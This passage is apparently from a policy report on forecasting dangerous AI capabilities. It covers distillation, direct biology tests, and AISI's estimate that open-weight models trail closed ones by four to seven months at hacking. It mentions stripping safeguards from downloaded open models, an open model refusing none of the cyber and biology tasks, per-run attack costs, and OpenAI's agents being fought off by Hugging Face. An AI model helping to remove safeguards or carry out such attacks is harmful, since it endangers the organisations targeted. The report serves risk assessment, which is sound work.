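The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about exploits. This is plausible but uncertain, partly because Anthropic has found that a distilled model can pick up dangerous skills even from answers that hardly mention them. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who relied on the general benchmarks would have overestimated Kimi K3's hacking ability. The same could happen in biology, where Anthropic also filters dangerous requests.

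Direct tests avoid this problem, and a biology test is the natural evidence for a decision about biology. Tests on a computer take days, so developers can run them on every new model. Because laboratory trials take many months, developers can use them only occasionally, to check whether the quick tests are still valid. SecureBio wants evaluators to use the same test in the same configuration each time, since otherwise a change in scores may reflect a change in the test. Developers could also share the results with each other before a model's release, because the six members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information about worrying capabilities.

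### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models reach a given level of hacking some months after closed models do, so closed models give advance warning of what open ones will be able to do, somewhat as a building permit gives advance warning of a house. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

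The lag depends on the test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On the longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it uses fewer simulated networks. AISI also didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

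The open models are also cheaper to run. One full run on the simulated corporate network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

Once a closed model shows a new hacking skill, defenders have perhaps four to seven months before anyone can download an open model with a similar skill and strip out its safeguards. After that, no developer can withdraw the copies or monitor how people use them. Yao argues that open models can also strengthen defences, and Hugging Face used open models when it fought off OpenAI's agents.

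The lag is less regular than it sounds, and AISI warns against using it to predict when an open model will match Mythos. Counting from Mythos's announcement in April, the lag would put that between August and November 2026, but AISI's comparison covers advances only up to February, so it can't show whether open models will repeat the jump that came next. Kimi K3 had partly caught up by July, when it completed the corporate network attack in one of ten attempts, but it was still far behind at writing exploits.

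The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also says that its cyber figures can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Other evidence does suggest a similar lag in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. AISI, using outside data, put the general lag at four to eight months in late 2025.

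If the lag in biology is about six months, a government with an 18-month task has to start a year before any closed model becomes dangerous. The first alarming biology result from a closed model would come too late to start that task, but would still leave time to decide whether a developer should release a similar model's weights.
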